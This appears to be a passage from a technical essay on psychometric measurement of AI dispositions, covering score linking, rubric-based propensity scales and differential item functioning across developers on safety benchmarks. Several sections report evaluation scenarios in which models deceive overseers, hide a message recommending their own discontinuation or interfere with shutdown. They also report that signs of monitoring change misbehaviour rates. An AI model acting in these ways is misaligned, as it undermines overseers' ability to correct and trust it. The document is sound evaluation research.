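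The evaluator can also combine both suites into one table and fit a single response model to it. Joint fitting still needs AI models tested on both suites or scenarios included in both, because otherwise no data link the two suites' scales. It puts every threshold on one scale and gives each AI model one θ, but it assumes that the same θ underlies responses to both suites. If that assumption is wrong, the software still returns a θ, which mostly reflects whichever suite has more scenarios or higher discriminations.

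### A worked link

Suppose that the same models have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2 on suite A, and a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on suite B. The simplest link gives each model the same standing on both scales, in standard deviations from the mean:

(θ_A − 0.4) / 1.2 = (θ_B + 0.1) / 0.8

θ_A = 1.5θ_B + 0.55

A model with θ_B = 0.7 is one standard deviation above the mean on B. Its score converts to 1.6, one standard deviation above the mean on A. Thresholds convert by the same formula, and discriminations are divided by 1.5. A scenario with a = 1.2 and b = 0.5 on B's scale therefore has a = 0.8 and b = 1.3 on A's. The model's chance of misbehaving in this scenario is σ(0.24), or 56%, on either scale.

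The formula uses only the mean and standard deviation of each suite's scores, so the link doesn't depend on which model got which score. Shuffling suite B's scores among the models at random wouldn't change it. The formula would therefore give a link even if A measured deception and B measured something unrelated.

A disposition score carried over from one suite to another can be badly wrong. Wang and colleagues ran the same 18 models on AgentHarm (harmful tasks) and InjecAgent (planted instructions). Llama-3.1-8B had the safest score on AgentHarm, about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. A link between the two suites would predict the same position on InjecAgent, but the model scored about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean there, and only one model did worse.

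Even when two suites correlate, a linked score is a poor forecast. If A and B correlate at 0.45, the best linear prediction of θ_A for the model with θ_B = 0.7 is 0.4 + 0.45 × 1.2 = 0.94, rather than the linked score of 1.6. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 95% of models with that B score would fall between −1.2 and 3.0 on A, which is only slightly narrower than the 95% range for all models, −2.0 to 2.8.

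### Testing whether the disposition is the same

The obvious check is to correlate the two sets of scores, but noise makes suites look less alike than they are. A suite's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences between models rather than noise. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be without noise. With an observed correlation of 0.45 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, this gives

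0.45 / √(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.60

With these reliabilities, two suites that measured exactly the same disposition would correlate at only about 0.75, so the 0.45 should be judged against 0.75. A corrected correlation of 0.60 means the dispositions share 36% of their variance, so a score on B is informative about A but can't replace a score on A.

This conclusion needs many models. If 18 models produced the 0.45, the 95% confidence interval after correction runs from about −0.03 to 1.01, so the suites could be unrelated or identical. With 134 models, as in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, it runs from 0.41 to 0.77. (Both intervals treat the models as independent and the reliabilities as known, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

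The answer also depends on what the evaluator counts as noise. In Wang and colleagues' data, random halves of each benchmark agreed so closely that correcting for noise would barely change the median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks. But Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, so reliabilities based on those halves leave out variation between runs and may be too high. Using reliabilities that are too low would exaggerate the agreement between benchmarks, and may even produce a correlation above 1.

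A corrected correlation close to 1 would mean that the two suites put the tested models in nearly the same order, with similar relative gaps between their scores. It wouldn't show why, and the reason could again be capability or shared training.

Comparing joint fits uses more of the data. The evaluator fits both suites with one factor, then with a separate factor for each suite, letting the two factors correlate. Suppose that two equivalent versions of suite A correlate at 0.8, two versions of suite B correlate at 0.7, and each version of A correlates at 0.45 with each version of B. A single factor needs loadings of 0.89 for A and 0.84 for B to reproduce the 0.8 and the 0.7, but those loadings predict a correlation of 0.75 between the suites, far above 0.45. Two factors that correlate at 0.60 reproduce all three values.

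That is the same 0.60 as before, so with one total score per version, comparing the fits adds nothing to the corrected correlation. The comparison is more useful when the evaluator fits individual scenarios, because it can then show, for example, that half of suite B's scenarios group with suite A's and the other half don't. If two factors fit better, the suites may measure different dispositions, or they may differ only in answer format or in how the evaluators scored them. If one factor fits just as well, the sample may have been too small to detect the second. With a very large sample, the comparison can reject a single factor even when the two factors correlate at 0.98 and the difference has no practical importance. The estimated correlation between the factors is therefore more informative than which solution fits better.

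The most demanding test is to estimate θ on suite A, predict how each model will behave on suite B, and only then look at the results from B. The prediction should also beat one based on capability alone. Wang and colleagues did something similar with correlations. Across 19 models, after adjusting for scores on two knowledge tests, safety on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with resistance to a separate set of jailbreak prompts. The interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm and the jailbreak set also both measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence of transfer only between similar suites.

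It is less clear whether scores carry over to less similar tests. R-Judge tests whether a model recognizes unsafe actions in a transcript. Wang and colleagues compared models' R-Judge scores with how well they avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The association was 0.41 across 18 models and 0.23 across 25.

If models' scores on suite A predict their scores on suite B, that justifies using A as a stand-in for B, at least for models like those tested. But the prediction could succeed even if the two suites measure different dispositions. A failed prediction is also ambiguous, because if almost every model behaves perfectly on suite B, there is little variation in scores to predict.

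A difference in average scores between domains is weak evidence for or against carrying an estimate from one to the other. According to *PropensityBench* (2025), safety weaknesses depend heavily on the domain, and models consistently show stronger harmful tendencies in cybersecurity and self-proliferation. But unless the models' ranking also changes between domains, lower thresholds could explain the difference, as with V4-Pro's two deception scores.

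### Putting tasks on a fixed scale

The links described so far depend on which models took the suites. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) fix the scale before testing any model. For each disposition, they write a rubric with levels from −3 to +3. GPT-4.1 then uses the rubric to estimate, for each question, the lowest and highest levels at which a model would still answer correctly. When fitting the response model, the evaluator needs to estimate only θ. The evaluator can therefore place a single model on the scale without testing any others, and can add a new suite once GPT-4.1 has annotated it.

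They use a band because too much and too little of a disposition can both lead to failure. Suppose a model must pick the pot with more money, and the red pot holds $100 while the blue one holds $101. A slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference for red will. The probability of success is

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

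where b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the band and r is half its width. The first σ becomes small when θ is too low, and the second when θ is too high. The slope a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 is steeper for narrow bands. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes success certain at the middle of the band, however narrow the band is. If b_u goes to infinity, the formula turns into the ordinary two-parameter response model, with success in place of misbehaviour.

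One of their questions offers a red car that does 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that does 14.9 and a yellow one that does 21.2. Yellow is correct, and GPT-4.1 gave the question a band from −2 to +2, where positive levels mean a preference for red. With a = 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

| θ | Chance of choosing the yellow car |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| −1 or +1 | 90% |
| −2 or +2 | 54% |
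| −3 or +3 | 17% |

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied four dispositions: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, which is the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. They wrote about 350 questions for each, and kept them easy so that wrong answers would reflect bias rather than inability. Twelve models answered with no system prompt and under seven system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), which ranged from an absolute preference for one extreme to an absolute preference for the other. The estimated θ usually followed the instructions closely. The correlation was at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and disposition, with exceptions such as 0.12 for Nvidia's Nemotron on extraversion.

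They then tested whether the rubrics help predict if a model will answer other questions correctly. They trained a classifier on 18 ratings of the abilities that each question demands, then trained it again with the disposition bands added. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing). One test used 360 reading questions, half of which had no answer in the text. The average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.69 without the band for ultracrepidarianism, and adding that band raised it by 0.016 to 0.019.

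Another test used 12 models and six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exams. When the classifier had to predict answers on a benchmark left out of its training, the bands raised AUROC by 0.019 on average (p = 0.0068), and it rose for 10 of the 12 models. When training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.0015 (p = 0.38).

The gain is small, but it is encouraging that it appeared on unseen benchmarks, where a fixed scale ought to help. The experiments don't quite support the abstract's claim that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on held-out tasks, because the classifier received the questions' bands but never the model's θ. The results do show that the rubrics capture something about questions that carries over from one benchmark to another. One could test whether a model's θ also carries over by putting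 the θ estimated from the 350 questions into the formula with the bands of an unseen benchmark, then checking whether the predictions are more accurate than ones based on the model's average success rate. The published data should be nearly enough to do this.

### The October 2026 battery

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the rubrics from four dispositions to 28. The new ones, most of them taken from research on human psychology, include need for power, conformity, altruism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. GPT-4o wrote the battery's 8,376 multiple-choice questions for settings such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Each question came with an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then assigned its own band from the question and rubric without seeing the intended one.

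The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both limits differed by at most one level for 83.2%. Exact agreement ranged from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy. A one-level difference can change the chance of success a lot. For a model with θ = 2 (again with a = 1), a band from −3 to +2 gives a 52% chance, while a band from −3 to +1 gives 17%.

The errors were also systematic, with GPT-5.1 tending to extend bands that were supposed to stop at 0 and to shorten long ones. These errors nearly cancel over the whole battery, but they wouldn't cancel in a suite made up mostly of one kind of question, and every model's θ on that suite would shift. A rubric replaces dependence on a sample of models with dependence on the annotator.

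Romero and colleagues say that agreement between the bands shows only internal consistency, because the same rubrics guided the writing and the annotation. They haven't yet estimated θ for any AI system. The battery also makes little use of the two-sided formula. Every intended band reaches one end of the scale, so each question is designed to detect bias in only one direction, and a one-sided response model would work almost as well.

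### From prompted preferences to unprompted misbehaviour

Most of the evidence for the two-sided response model comes from AI models that had been told how to behave. If a system prompt tells a model to have an absolute preference for certainty and the estimated θ is near +3, the method has recovered the instruction, which is a reasonable first check. But evaluators worried about deception need to measure tendencies that nobody asked for and that developers have usually trained against.

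On the risk questions, θ explained the models' answers much less well without a system prompt. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measure this with a pseudo-R², on which 0 means no better than a constant guess and 1 is perfect. Under the strongest instruction to avoid risk, the twelve models had values between 0.81 and 0.86. Without instructions, eleven of the twelve had values of 0.12 or less. Some of this drop is expected, because an unbiased model answers nearly everything correctly and leaves little to explain. But GPT-4o and o1 both had an estimated θ of −1.34, a clear lean towards risk, with a pseudo-R² of −0.03. Those two estimates shouldn't be carried over to another suite, because they explain the models' answers no better than a constant guess even on this one.

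Serious misbehaviour poses a further problem because it is rare. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) uses 11 environments in which a model could act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommends discontinuing it. The first versions of these environments typically produced no misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves in 0.1% of runs will show no cases in 300 runs about three times out of four, and will then look the same as a model that never misbehaves. Both would get a low θ, but a suite with stronger temptations could separate them completely.

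Järviniemi and colleagues had to change their environments until misbehaviour appeared, and they warn that this can distort the analysis. Suppose a scenario includes a threat to the model, and an evaluator adjusts the scenario until the model misbehaves. If the model then misbehaves less once the threat is removed, the reason may only be that the evaluator tuned the scenario with the threat in it. To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of conditions.

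Voudouris and colleagues are more hopeful about extending results from harmless cases. Engineers estimate the strength of a bridge's materials without breaking the bridge, and evaluators could likewise study behaviour in safe settings and extrapolate to dangerous ones. This works only if the same conditions govern behaviour in both, which they call the main scientific challenge. The conditions behind a preference for red cars may have very little in common with those behind a willingness to deceive an overseer, since models have probably had no training against preferring red and have no reason to hide it. Ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge, seems a better candidate for extrapolation, since a model that bluffs about economics might also bluff about whether its code works. Testing the same models for both would take fairly little effort.

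### Which conditions trigger a disposition?

Voudouris and colleagues think patterns in scores are the wrong starting point for inferring dispositions. Their standard example of a disposition is fragility. A glass is fragile because it would break if hit hard enough, and one measures its fragility by finding the force at which it breaks. They write a disposition as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the conditions π and the system's properties θ. For capabilities, the relevant conditions are demands, such as the number of steps in a calculation. For propensities, they are incentives, such as an urgent plea from the user or a sign that nobody is monitoring.

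The evaluator has to propose these conditions, vary them, and find a way to measure them without relying on the model's behaviour. The evaluator also has to decide what is being tested, since a bare model and a product with safety filters are different systems.

They compare ordinary benchmarks to measuring the temperature of tea with a collection of odd indicators: a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and some tubes of unknown liquid. If five of the eight indicators react, the tea scores 62.5%. The score goes up when the tea gets hotter, but it isn't a temperature, and a different collection would give a different score. They accept that fitting θ and b is more sophisticated, but two scenarios can still have the same b for entirely different reasons. Estimates of θ also depend on the comparison group, so adding new models can change the score of a model that hasn't changed.

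Suppose, to take an example from Järviniemi and colleagues, that a model rarely interferes with its own shutdown. It may have little tendency to preserve itself, or little tendency to interfere with any process people have set up. Both explanations fit the score, but they lead to different predictions for a suite where the threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown. Comparing cases where interference would save the model with cases where it would achieve nothing could show which explanation is right. Adding more shutdown scenarios of the same kind won't.

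The best reply is that the objection applies only to response models that fit θ without a theory. Voudouris and colleagues concede this and mention the linear logistic test model as an exception. It builds each scenario's threshold from stated conditions. Suppose a basic scenario has a threshold of 2, a deadline lowers the threshold by 0.8, and a sign of monitoring raises it by 0.5. A scenario with both then has a threshold of 1.7, even if nobody has run it. With a = 1, an AI model with θ = 0.5 would misbehave in it with probability σ(−1.2), or 23%. The evaluator can then test the theory by running the scenario.

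The dependence on the comparison group is also a limited problem. If the response model holds, adding AI models to the group changes only the zero and the unit of the scale, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and fixed anchor scenarios prevent even that. If the response model doesn't hold, the change in scores helps reveal this.

Järviniemi and colleagues come close to combining the two approaches. They varied 12 conditions independently, including threats to replace the model, human review of its actions and irrelevant filler text, and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. They fitted a logistic formula in which each condition adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of misbehaviour. Conditions relevant to whether misbehaviour would benefit the model explained about as much of the misbehaviour as the other conditions did. Giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict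 with what people want, and explicitly discouraging misbehaviour had some of the largest effects.

But when they pool the data, they give every combination of model and environment its own intercept. A model's overall level of misbehaviour can therefore differ between environments, and the analysis doesn't estimate a general θ that could be carried over. It might instead carry over the effect of a condition, which the pooled formula holds constant across models and environments. Holding that effect constant is also an invariance assumption, and it may be false, because more capable models tended to react more strongly to goal conflict and individual models varied substantially.

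Specifying the conditions makes it easier to test whether a measurement carries over, but doesn't settle the question. If a deadline doubles the odds of deception in coding tasks, an evaluator can add the same deadline to customer-service tasks and see whether the odds double there too.

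## How can one tell whether a scenario works differently for different developers' models?

Suppose 55% of developer B's models misbehave in a scenario, compared with 35% of developer A's. To tell whether this gap is impact (a real difference in disposition) or DIF (the scenario working differently for the two developers' models), an analyst groups models with similar levels of the disposition, compares the developers within each group, and estimates the size of any remaining difference. The analyst then inspects the scenario to find out why that difference arises.

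### The Mantel–Haenszel procedure

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure, which came into psychometrics from biostatistics, needs only counts. The analyst sorts the models into strata with similar total scores, then counts how many of each developer's models misbehaved in the scenario under study. In this invented example, each developer has 20 models in each stratum:

| Stratum | A misbehaved | A didn't | B misbehaved | B didn't | Odds ratio, B to A |
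|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low disposition | 4 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 2.67 |
| High disposition | 10 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 2.33 |

The odds of misbehaviour are the number of models that misbehaved divided by the number that didn't. In the low stratum the odds are 8/12 for B and 4/16 for A, so B's are 2.67 times as high. Mantel–Haenszel combines the strata into a common odds ratio. For each stratum it multiplies B's misbehaving models by A's well-behaved ones, and the reverse, and divides both products by the number of models in the stratum:

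(8 × 16/40 + 14 × 10/40) / (4 × 12/40 + 10 × 6/40) = 6.7/2.7 = 2.48

Here the odds of misbehaviour are about two and a half times as high for B's models as for A's models in the same stratum. Without DIF, the ratio would be about 1.

To test significance, the analyst works out how many of A's models would have misbehaved if the developer made no difference. In the low stratum, 12 of the 40 models misbehaved, so A's expected share is 6. In the high stratum it is 12, for a total of 18, but only 14 of A's models misbehaved. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten (p = 0.10), and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.95 to 6.5. So even with 40 models from each developer, the analyst can't rule out that the scenario has no DIF. Detecting an odds ratio of 2.48 with 80% probability would take roughly 90 models from each developer, and more if the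 analyst tests many scenarios at once.

With only two strata, the matching is also rough. Suppose that within each stratum, B's models average 0.3 higher in θ than A's. In a scenario with a = 1.2, this adds about 0.36 to the difference in log-odds. The log of 2.48 is 0.91, so more than a third of the apparent DIF would be impact. Narrower strata would match the models better but leave fewer of them in each stratum.

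### Measuring the size of the difference

With enough models, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so analysts also classify DIF by its size. The Educational Testing Service multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35 and calls the result delta. The invented scenario has a delta of −2.35 × 0.91, or −2.1. The sign depends only on which developer's odds are the numerator. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) gives the usual cut-offs, which class DIF as negligible if the absolute value of delta is below 1, moderate from 1 to 1.5, and large from 1.5 upwards. If a model from A has a 50% chance of misbehaving, a matched model from B has a chance of about 60% where moderate DIF begins and 65% where large DIF begins. In the invented scenario, where the odds ratio is 2.48,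 it has a 71% chance.

The invented scenario's estimated DIF is therefore large but not statistically significant, because there is too little data to trust the estimate.

Delta depends on both how far a scenario's threshold (b) moves and how well the scenario discriminates (a). If b is one unit lower for B's models, the size of delta is 2.35 × a, which is 2.8 (large) when a = 1.2 but 1.4 (moderate) when a = 0.6. For comparison, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* found an average threshold shift of 1.14 between English and other languages on mathematics problems. A shift of that size gives a delta of 2.7 when a = 1.

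A method called SIBTEST uses proportions instead of odds, averaging the difference between the groups' rates across the strata. In the example, the difference is 20 percentage points in both strata, far above the usual cut-off of 8.8 points for large DIF. SIBTEST can also test a bundle of scenarios together. This could help if, say, every scenario about shutdown works slightly differently for one developer's models, but none differs enough to detect by itself.

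An analyst who reports only the label "negligible" or "large" should name the scheme behind it. One common measure of DIF is how much a pseudo-R² rises when the analyst adds developer to the prediction. A rise of 0.10 is negligible under one published set of cut-offs, where the negligible range ends at 0.13, but large under another, where the large range starts at 0.07. Cichrová and colleagues ran simulations to reconcile such schemes.

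### Logistic regression

Logistic regression doesn't require strata. The analyst predicts the log-odds of misbehaviour in the scenario from each model's disposition and developer:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

G is 0 for A's models and 1 for B's. β₃ allows the gap between the developers to change with θ. DIF is non-uniform if β₃ isn't zero, and uniform if β₃ is zero but β₂ isn't. The analyst fits the formula with and without the β₂ and β₃ terms and tests whether they improve the fit.

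Mantel–Haenszel can miss non-uniform DIF completely. In the earlier example, b was 0.5 for both developers' models, but a was 1.2 for A's and 0.6 for B's. That gives β₂ = 0.3 and β₃ = −0.6. B's log-odds are 1.2 higher than A's at θ = −1.5 and 1.2 lower at θ = 2.5. With equal numbers of models at those two levels, these differences cancel and the expected rates give a common odds ratio of exactly 1.

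Detecting the interaction takes even more data than detecting a uniform difference. In the invented counts, the log of the odds ratio is 0.98 in the low stratum and 0.85 in the high one. The 95% interval for the change between strata runs from −2.1 to 1.8, so the DIF could be uniform or could reverse direction between the strata.

Both procedures usually use an observed score in place of θ. Wallin and Huang explain that matching on the total score works if no item has DIF and all items discriminate equally. If discriminations vary, models with the same total score may have different distributions of θ in the two groups. If one group also has a higher average θ, a scenario without DIF can appear to have it. This matters for safety benchmarks, where discriminations vary about tenfold.

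### Multiple-group response models and bad anchors

A multiple-group response model avoids this problem by estimating θ and every scenario's parameters together. The analyst sets the mean and standard deviation of θ to 0 and 1 for A's models and lets the software estimate them for B's. Each anchor has the same a and b for both developers, which puts all the models on one scale. For each remaining scenario, the analyst compares a fit in which a and b are equal across developers with one in which they may differ.

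This also estimates impact, but it adds two parameters per scenario for every extra developer. A simpler version, the multiple-indicator multiple-cause (MIMIC) model, assumes that a is the same for all developers and estimates only a shift in the intercept, so in that form it can't detect non-uniform DIF.

If an anchor has DIF itself, everything measured against it comes out wrong. Here is Wallin and Huang's five-item example again, with a column added for matching on the total score (an approximation for items of similar difficulty):

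| Item | True DIF | Item 5 as anchor | Matching on total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.65 |

Using item 5 as the anchor doesn't change the predicted responses, so no amount of data from these items would reveal the mistake. On the delta scale, the three sound items now have large DIF of 1.9, while the two faulty items appear to have negligible DIF. An evaluator who dropped the flagged items would be left with the faulty ones.

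The data do determine the difference between any two items. Item 5 is 0.8 above item 1 in both accounts, so the analyst can be sure that the two work differently relative to each other, but not which of them causes the difference.

In Mantel–Haenszel and logistic regression, the matching score serves as the anchor. When an analyst matches on the total score, an item's apparent DIF is roughly its true DIF minus the average DIF of the other items. The resulting error is smaller than with item 5 as the anchor, but it still moves the fourth item from moderate to negligible on the delta scale.

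Analysts often respond by removing the item with the most DIF from the matching score and testing again, which is called purification. Removing item 5 restores item 4's DIF to 0.6, and removing item 4 as well leaves three sound items to match on. But if most scenarios in a suite tempted B's models more than A's, purification would tend to remove the sound ones. Evaluators have little basis for judging which scenarios are sound, since nobody has yet established a set that works the same way for all developers' models.

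### DIF from an unmeasured variable

A scenario can also have DIF because misbehaviour depends on something besides the disposition, θ. Chen, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data*, represent this with a second variable, η (eta). DIF appears if the response depends on η and η differs between the groups among respondents with the same θ.

Suppose the log-odds of misbehaviour are θ + 0.8η, where η is how readily a model goes along with questionable requests. If developer B has a looser refusal policy, so that its models are 1 unit higher in η than A's at every level of θ, their log-odds are 0.8 higher. A model from A with θ = 0 and η = 0 misbehaves half the time, and a matched model from B misbehaves 69% of the time. An analyst who measures only θ will find DIF with a delta of 1.9, which is large. (If η also varies within each developer's models,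 with a standard deviation of 1, the apparent DIF shrinks slightly, to about 0.72.)

Capability can have the same effect. In a scenario where a log file contradicts what the model is about to report, a model that doesn't notice the contradiction can't knowingly mislead anyone about it. If B's models notice it more often than A's, they have more opportunities to deceive, and at equal θ they'll deceive more often.

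Whether the second variable is a flaw depends on what the score is for. Chen and colleagues use the usual distinction between auxiliary dimensions, which a test measures on purpose, and nuisance dimensions, which it measures unintentionally. A developer's refusal policy is a nuisance dimension for an evaluator who wants to know how willing a model is to deceive, but a company choosing a model to deploy may want the score to reflect that policy.

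DIF tests can detect η only if some scenarios depend on it more than others. If the log-odds are θ + 0.8η in every scenario, the total score also measures θ + 0.8η. Models with the same total score then have the same log-odds in each scenario, whoever developed them, so no scenario has DIF, and B's models come out 0.8 higher on the log-odds scale. A suite can therefore pass every DIF test while measuring refusal policy as well as deception.

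### OpenAI and Anthropic on HarmBench

DIF tests between AI developers are rare, but Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) ran one on HarmBench in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. Using results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, they compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted models into three bands by estimated tendency to refuse, then applied Mantel–Haenszel to each of 398 prompts, with logistic regression as a check. They judged the two developer groups too small to rely on a multiple-group response model.

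Testing 398 prompts at the usual 5% level would flag about 20 by chance. To prevent this, the researchers simulated 5,000 tables of results in which the developer made no difference, and recorded the largest DIF statistic in each table. They flagged a prompt only if its statistic in the real data exceeded the 95th percentile of those maxima. Mantel–Haenszel flagged 13 prompts and logistic regression flagged 17.

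HarmBench contains 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 requests with a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately within each type, the Mantel–Haenszel test flagged only one prompt and logistic regression flagged two. When they matched within seven subject areas instead, the two methods flagged two and five prompts respectively, mostly in cybercrime.

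Differences in what models memorized in training, which weren't measured, could explain the drop. Stewart and colleagues point out that memorization mostly determines whether a model reproduces protected text, so two models with the same overall score could differ a lot on the copyright prompts. Matching within types removes that difference, but it could also hide a real difference between the developers. For example, if Anthropic's models were stricter about copyright in general, matching on the copyright score would turn that difference into impact. The researchers therefore don't claim that developer differences are absent.

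The drop from 13 flags to one is also partly due to the strict threshold. Stewart and colleagues report how many prompts exceeded their individual 95% cut-offs: 94 with a single score and 50 with matching by type, compared with about 20 expected by chance. By that count, matching by type roughly halved the number of suspect prompts. Among the direct requests, 27 of 199 exceeded their cut-offs, where chance would produce about 10.

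The single score has a problem too. The researchers' main response model estimates a separate discrimination for every prompt. A simpler version with equal discriminations is a special case of it, so the main model should fit the data at least as well. Yet with one factor it fitted much worse. Its AIC, a measure of fit where lower is better, was 25,806, compared with 17,158 for the simpler version, and the penalty for extra parameters accounts for only about 800 of the gap. The software probably failed to find a good solution. If the researchers took the θ for their single-score matching from this fit, some of the 13 flags may reflect bad matching. Repeating the test with θ from the simpler response model would show how many flags remain.

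The test also had little statistical power. OpenAI's models responded safely 86.6% of the time and Anthropic's 88.9%, so about three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model failed on a typical prompt. With so few failures spread over three bands, only an extreme difference could pass the threshold.

Stewart and colleagues also compared 48 closed models with 33 open-weight ones. The closed models were safer (77.6% against 50.7%), but no prompt was flagged for DIF under the strict threshold. This roughly fits impact without DIF, although 41 prompts exceeded their individual cut-offs, about twice as many as expected by chance.

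### Too few independent models

Models differ on individual prompts even when their dispositions match. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-item test couldn't distinguish on any of the study's eight benchmarks, yet these pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 of roughly 5,000 prompts. In 24 of the pairs, both models came from the same developer. A difference between one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model is therefore no evidence of a difference between the developers.

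The two deception suites cover at most three models from any developer, which is far too few for any of these procedures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cover many more, including 36 from Alibaba, 19 from Mistral and 17 from OpenAI, though only six from Anthropic. Their published results would support at least a rough DIF test between Alibaba's and Mistral's models.

Even the sample used by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gives unstable parameters for individual prompts. They split the models at random into two halves, fitted the response model to each half, and picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. A prompt can rank near the top partly by luck, for instance because it happens to separate the first half's safe and unsafe models perfectly, and its discrimination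 then drops in the second half.

The models were split into halves at random, so developers did not cause the drop. If one half had been A's models and the other half B's, the same drop would have looked exactly like non-uniform DIF. Selection alone could give a HarmBench prompt a = 2 among A's models and a = 0.76 among B's. Each half also contained many more models than any developer has in the sample.

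The researchers reduced the problem through regularization. They added priors (assumptions, made before seeing the data, about which values are plausible) that pull extreme parameters towards ordinary ones. With these priors, the top prompts kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. In a comparison of developers, regularization would make false DIF less common, but it would also shrink real differences in discrimination, so a small difference after regularization wouldn't prove invariance.

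The effective sample is even smaller because models from one developer share training data and methods. Four of Stewart and colleagues' 11 Anthropic entries cover only two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, each listed with and without extended thinking. The simulations used to set the DIF threshold draw each model's responses independently given θ, so a quirk shared by several related models counts as several separate pieces of evidence. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the DIF they found.

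If the quirks of *n* related models correlate at ρ (rho), then by a standard formula the models provide as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, eleven models provide as much information as 3.7 independent ones, and twenty-one provide as much as 4.2. Such correlation is a serious objection to any claim about how Anthropic's next model will respond to a prompt, but it matters less for a claim about the eleven models in the sample.

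Shared ancestry between different developers' models has the opposite effect. Models built on the same base tend to share its quirks, which can hide DIF that would appear between unrelated models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' list, for example, includes a DeepSeek model distilled into Meta's Llama, and Hermes models that Nous Research built on Llama.

Running the same models more often gives a more precise rate for each model, but it doesn't show how other models from the same developer would behave. For example, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, took 20 samples from each of 25 models on each of their scenarios, which test traits such as empathy and impulsiveness. That gave them 500 responses per scenario, but from only 25 models.

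Treating runs as separate respondents can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If each of the 80 models in the invented Mantel–Haenszel example gave the same response 20 times, the odds ratio would stay at 2.48, but the χ² statistic would rise from 2.7 to about 70, so a result that chance could easily explain would look certain. Real models' responses vary only a little between samples. The models Taubenfeld and colleagues tested mostly chose the same action in more than 90% of their samples, even where people were evenly divided.

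### Judges that score developers differently

Apparent DIF may come from the judge instead of the models. HELM Safety has two judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and Stewart and colleagues counted a response as safe only if both gave it full marks. Llama's mark could therefore correct for GPT-4o scoring OpenAI's models too high, but not for GPT-4o scoring Anthropic's models too low, because one low mark is enough to fail a response.

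A DIF test would detect such a bias only if the bias varied from prompt to prompt. A judge that was equally harsh on Anthropic's models on every prompt would lower their overall scores, and the bias would look like impact.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a response model that can separate the judge from what it judges. Nine language models rated social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. The log-odds of giving one rating rather than the next lower one are

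θ − δ − α − τ

where θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ (delta, unrelated to the DIF measure) is the difficulty of the question, α is the severity of the rater, and τ (tau) is the threshold for that rating. Sachdeva and Boudol then added a term for each combination of rater and group targeted by the comment. Of these 126 terms, 82 differed significantly from zero, so the raters applied different standards depending on whom a comment was about. For instance, all nine were quicker to see hatefulness in comments about Muslims than their general severity would predict.

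People wrote those comments, so the study doesn't test whether judges favour their own developer's models. The same method could test this if model responses replaced the comments and developers replaced the targeted groups. If GPT-4o were more lenient towards OpenAI's models than other judges are, the term for that combination of judge and developer would show it. The method still couldn't detect a bias common to all the judges, because the data would look the same if the developers' models really differed. Human ratings of a sample of responses from each developer's models could provide a reference for telling the two apart.

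The usual checks of a judge's accuracy are too small to show whether it makes more errors on one developer's models. Taubenfeld and colleagues reviewed 100 of their judge's decisions and found all 100 correct, which makes an overall error rate above 3% unlikely. But if only ten of those decisions concerned one developer's models, the judge could be wrong about that developer's models 26% of the time and still have a 5% chance of getting all ten right.

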